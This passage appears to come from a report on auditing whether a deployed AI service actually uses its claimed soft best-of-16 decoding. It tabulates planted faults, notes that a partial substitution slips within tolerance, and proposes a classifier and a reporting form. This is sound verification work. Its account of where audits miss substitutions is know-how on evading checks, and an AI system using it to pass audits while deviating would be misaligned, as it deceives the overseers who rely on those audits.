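Four possible texts give seven pairs of complementary events, such as "ends in a" and "ends in b", so the auditor can check all of them. The next table shows how the plan performs with 600 responses.

| Decoder behind the service | Distance from stated procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-16, as stated | 0 | Passes at least 88% of the time |
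| Beta twice as large (a multiplier of 3 instead of 9) | 0.223 | Almost always fails |
| Four candidates | 0.138 | Fails at least 77% of the time, otherwise inconclusive |
| Four candidates for a third of requests | 0.046 | Passes less than 40% of the time, otherwise inconclusive |
| Reward ignored | 0.465 | Almost always fails |
| Returns bb whenever it selects ab | 0.128 | Almost always fails |

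The last fault leaves the average reward unchanged. The service that uses four candidates for a third of requests isn't running the stated procedure, but its error is within the tolerance, so this plan shouldn't fail it. Replay would be better for detecting that substitution.

For real text, the auditor can't list every event. Testing ten chosen events, such as refusals, very long answers and low rewards, would require about 800 responses to have an 80% chance of approving a correct service, if the auditor knows the procedure's proportions accurately from a much larger private sample. A pass would apply only to how often those ten events occur, averaged over the prompts. The auditor should therefore also train a classifier on prompts and responses to look for other differences, and measure how often it detects the planted faults.

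The report should let a reader see how hard the auditor looked. Singh recommends stating the tolerance, the sample size used and the size required, and releasing individual outputs. A form for this audit could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Soft best-of-16, with named model versions and beta; within 0.10 of the target |
| Scope | Prompt source, dates, times of day and account type |
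| Access | Delivered text; private copies of both models |
| Tolerance | 0.10 in total: 0.03 for the procedure and 0.07 for the service |
| Sample size | 600 used, 600 required |
| Result | Pass, fail or inconclusive, with the interval for every event |
| Planted faults | Each fault, its distance and how often the tests detected it |
| Changes to the plan | Any extra samples or tests, with reasons |
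| Not tested | Other prompts, rare harms and later updates |
| Released material | Prompts, responses, scores and test code |
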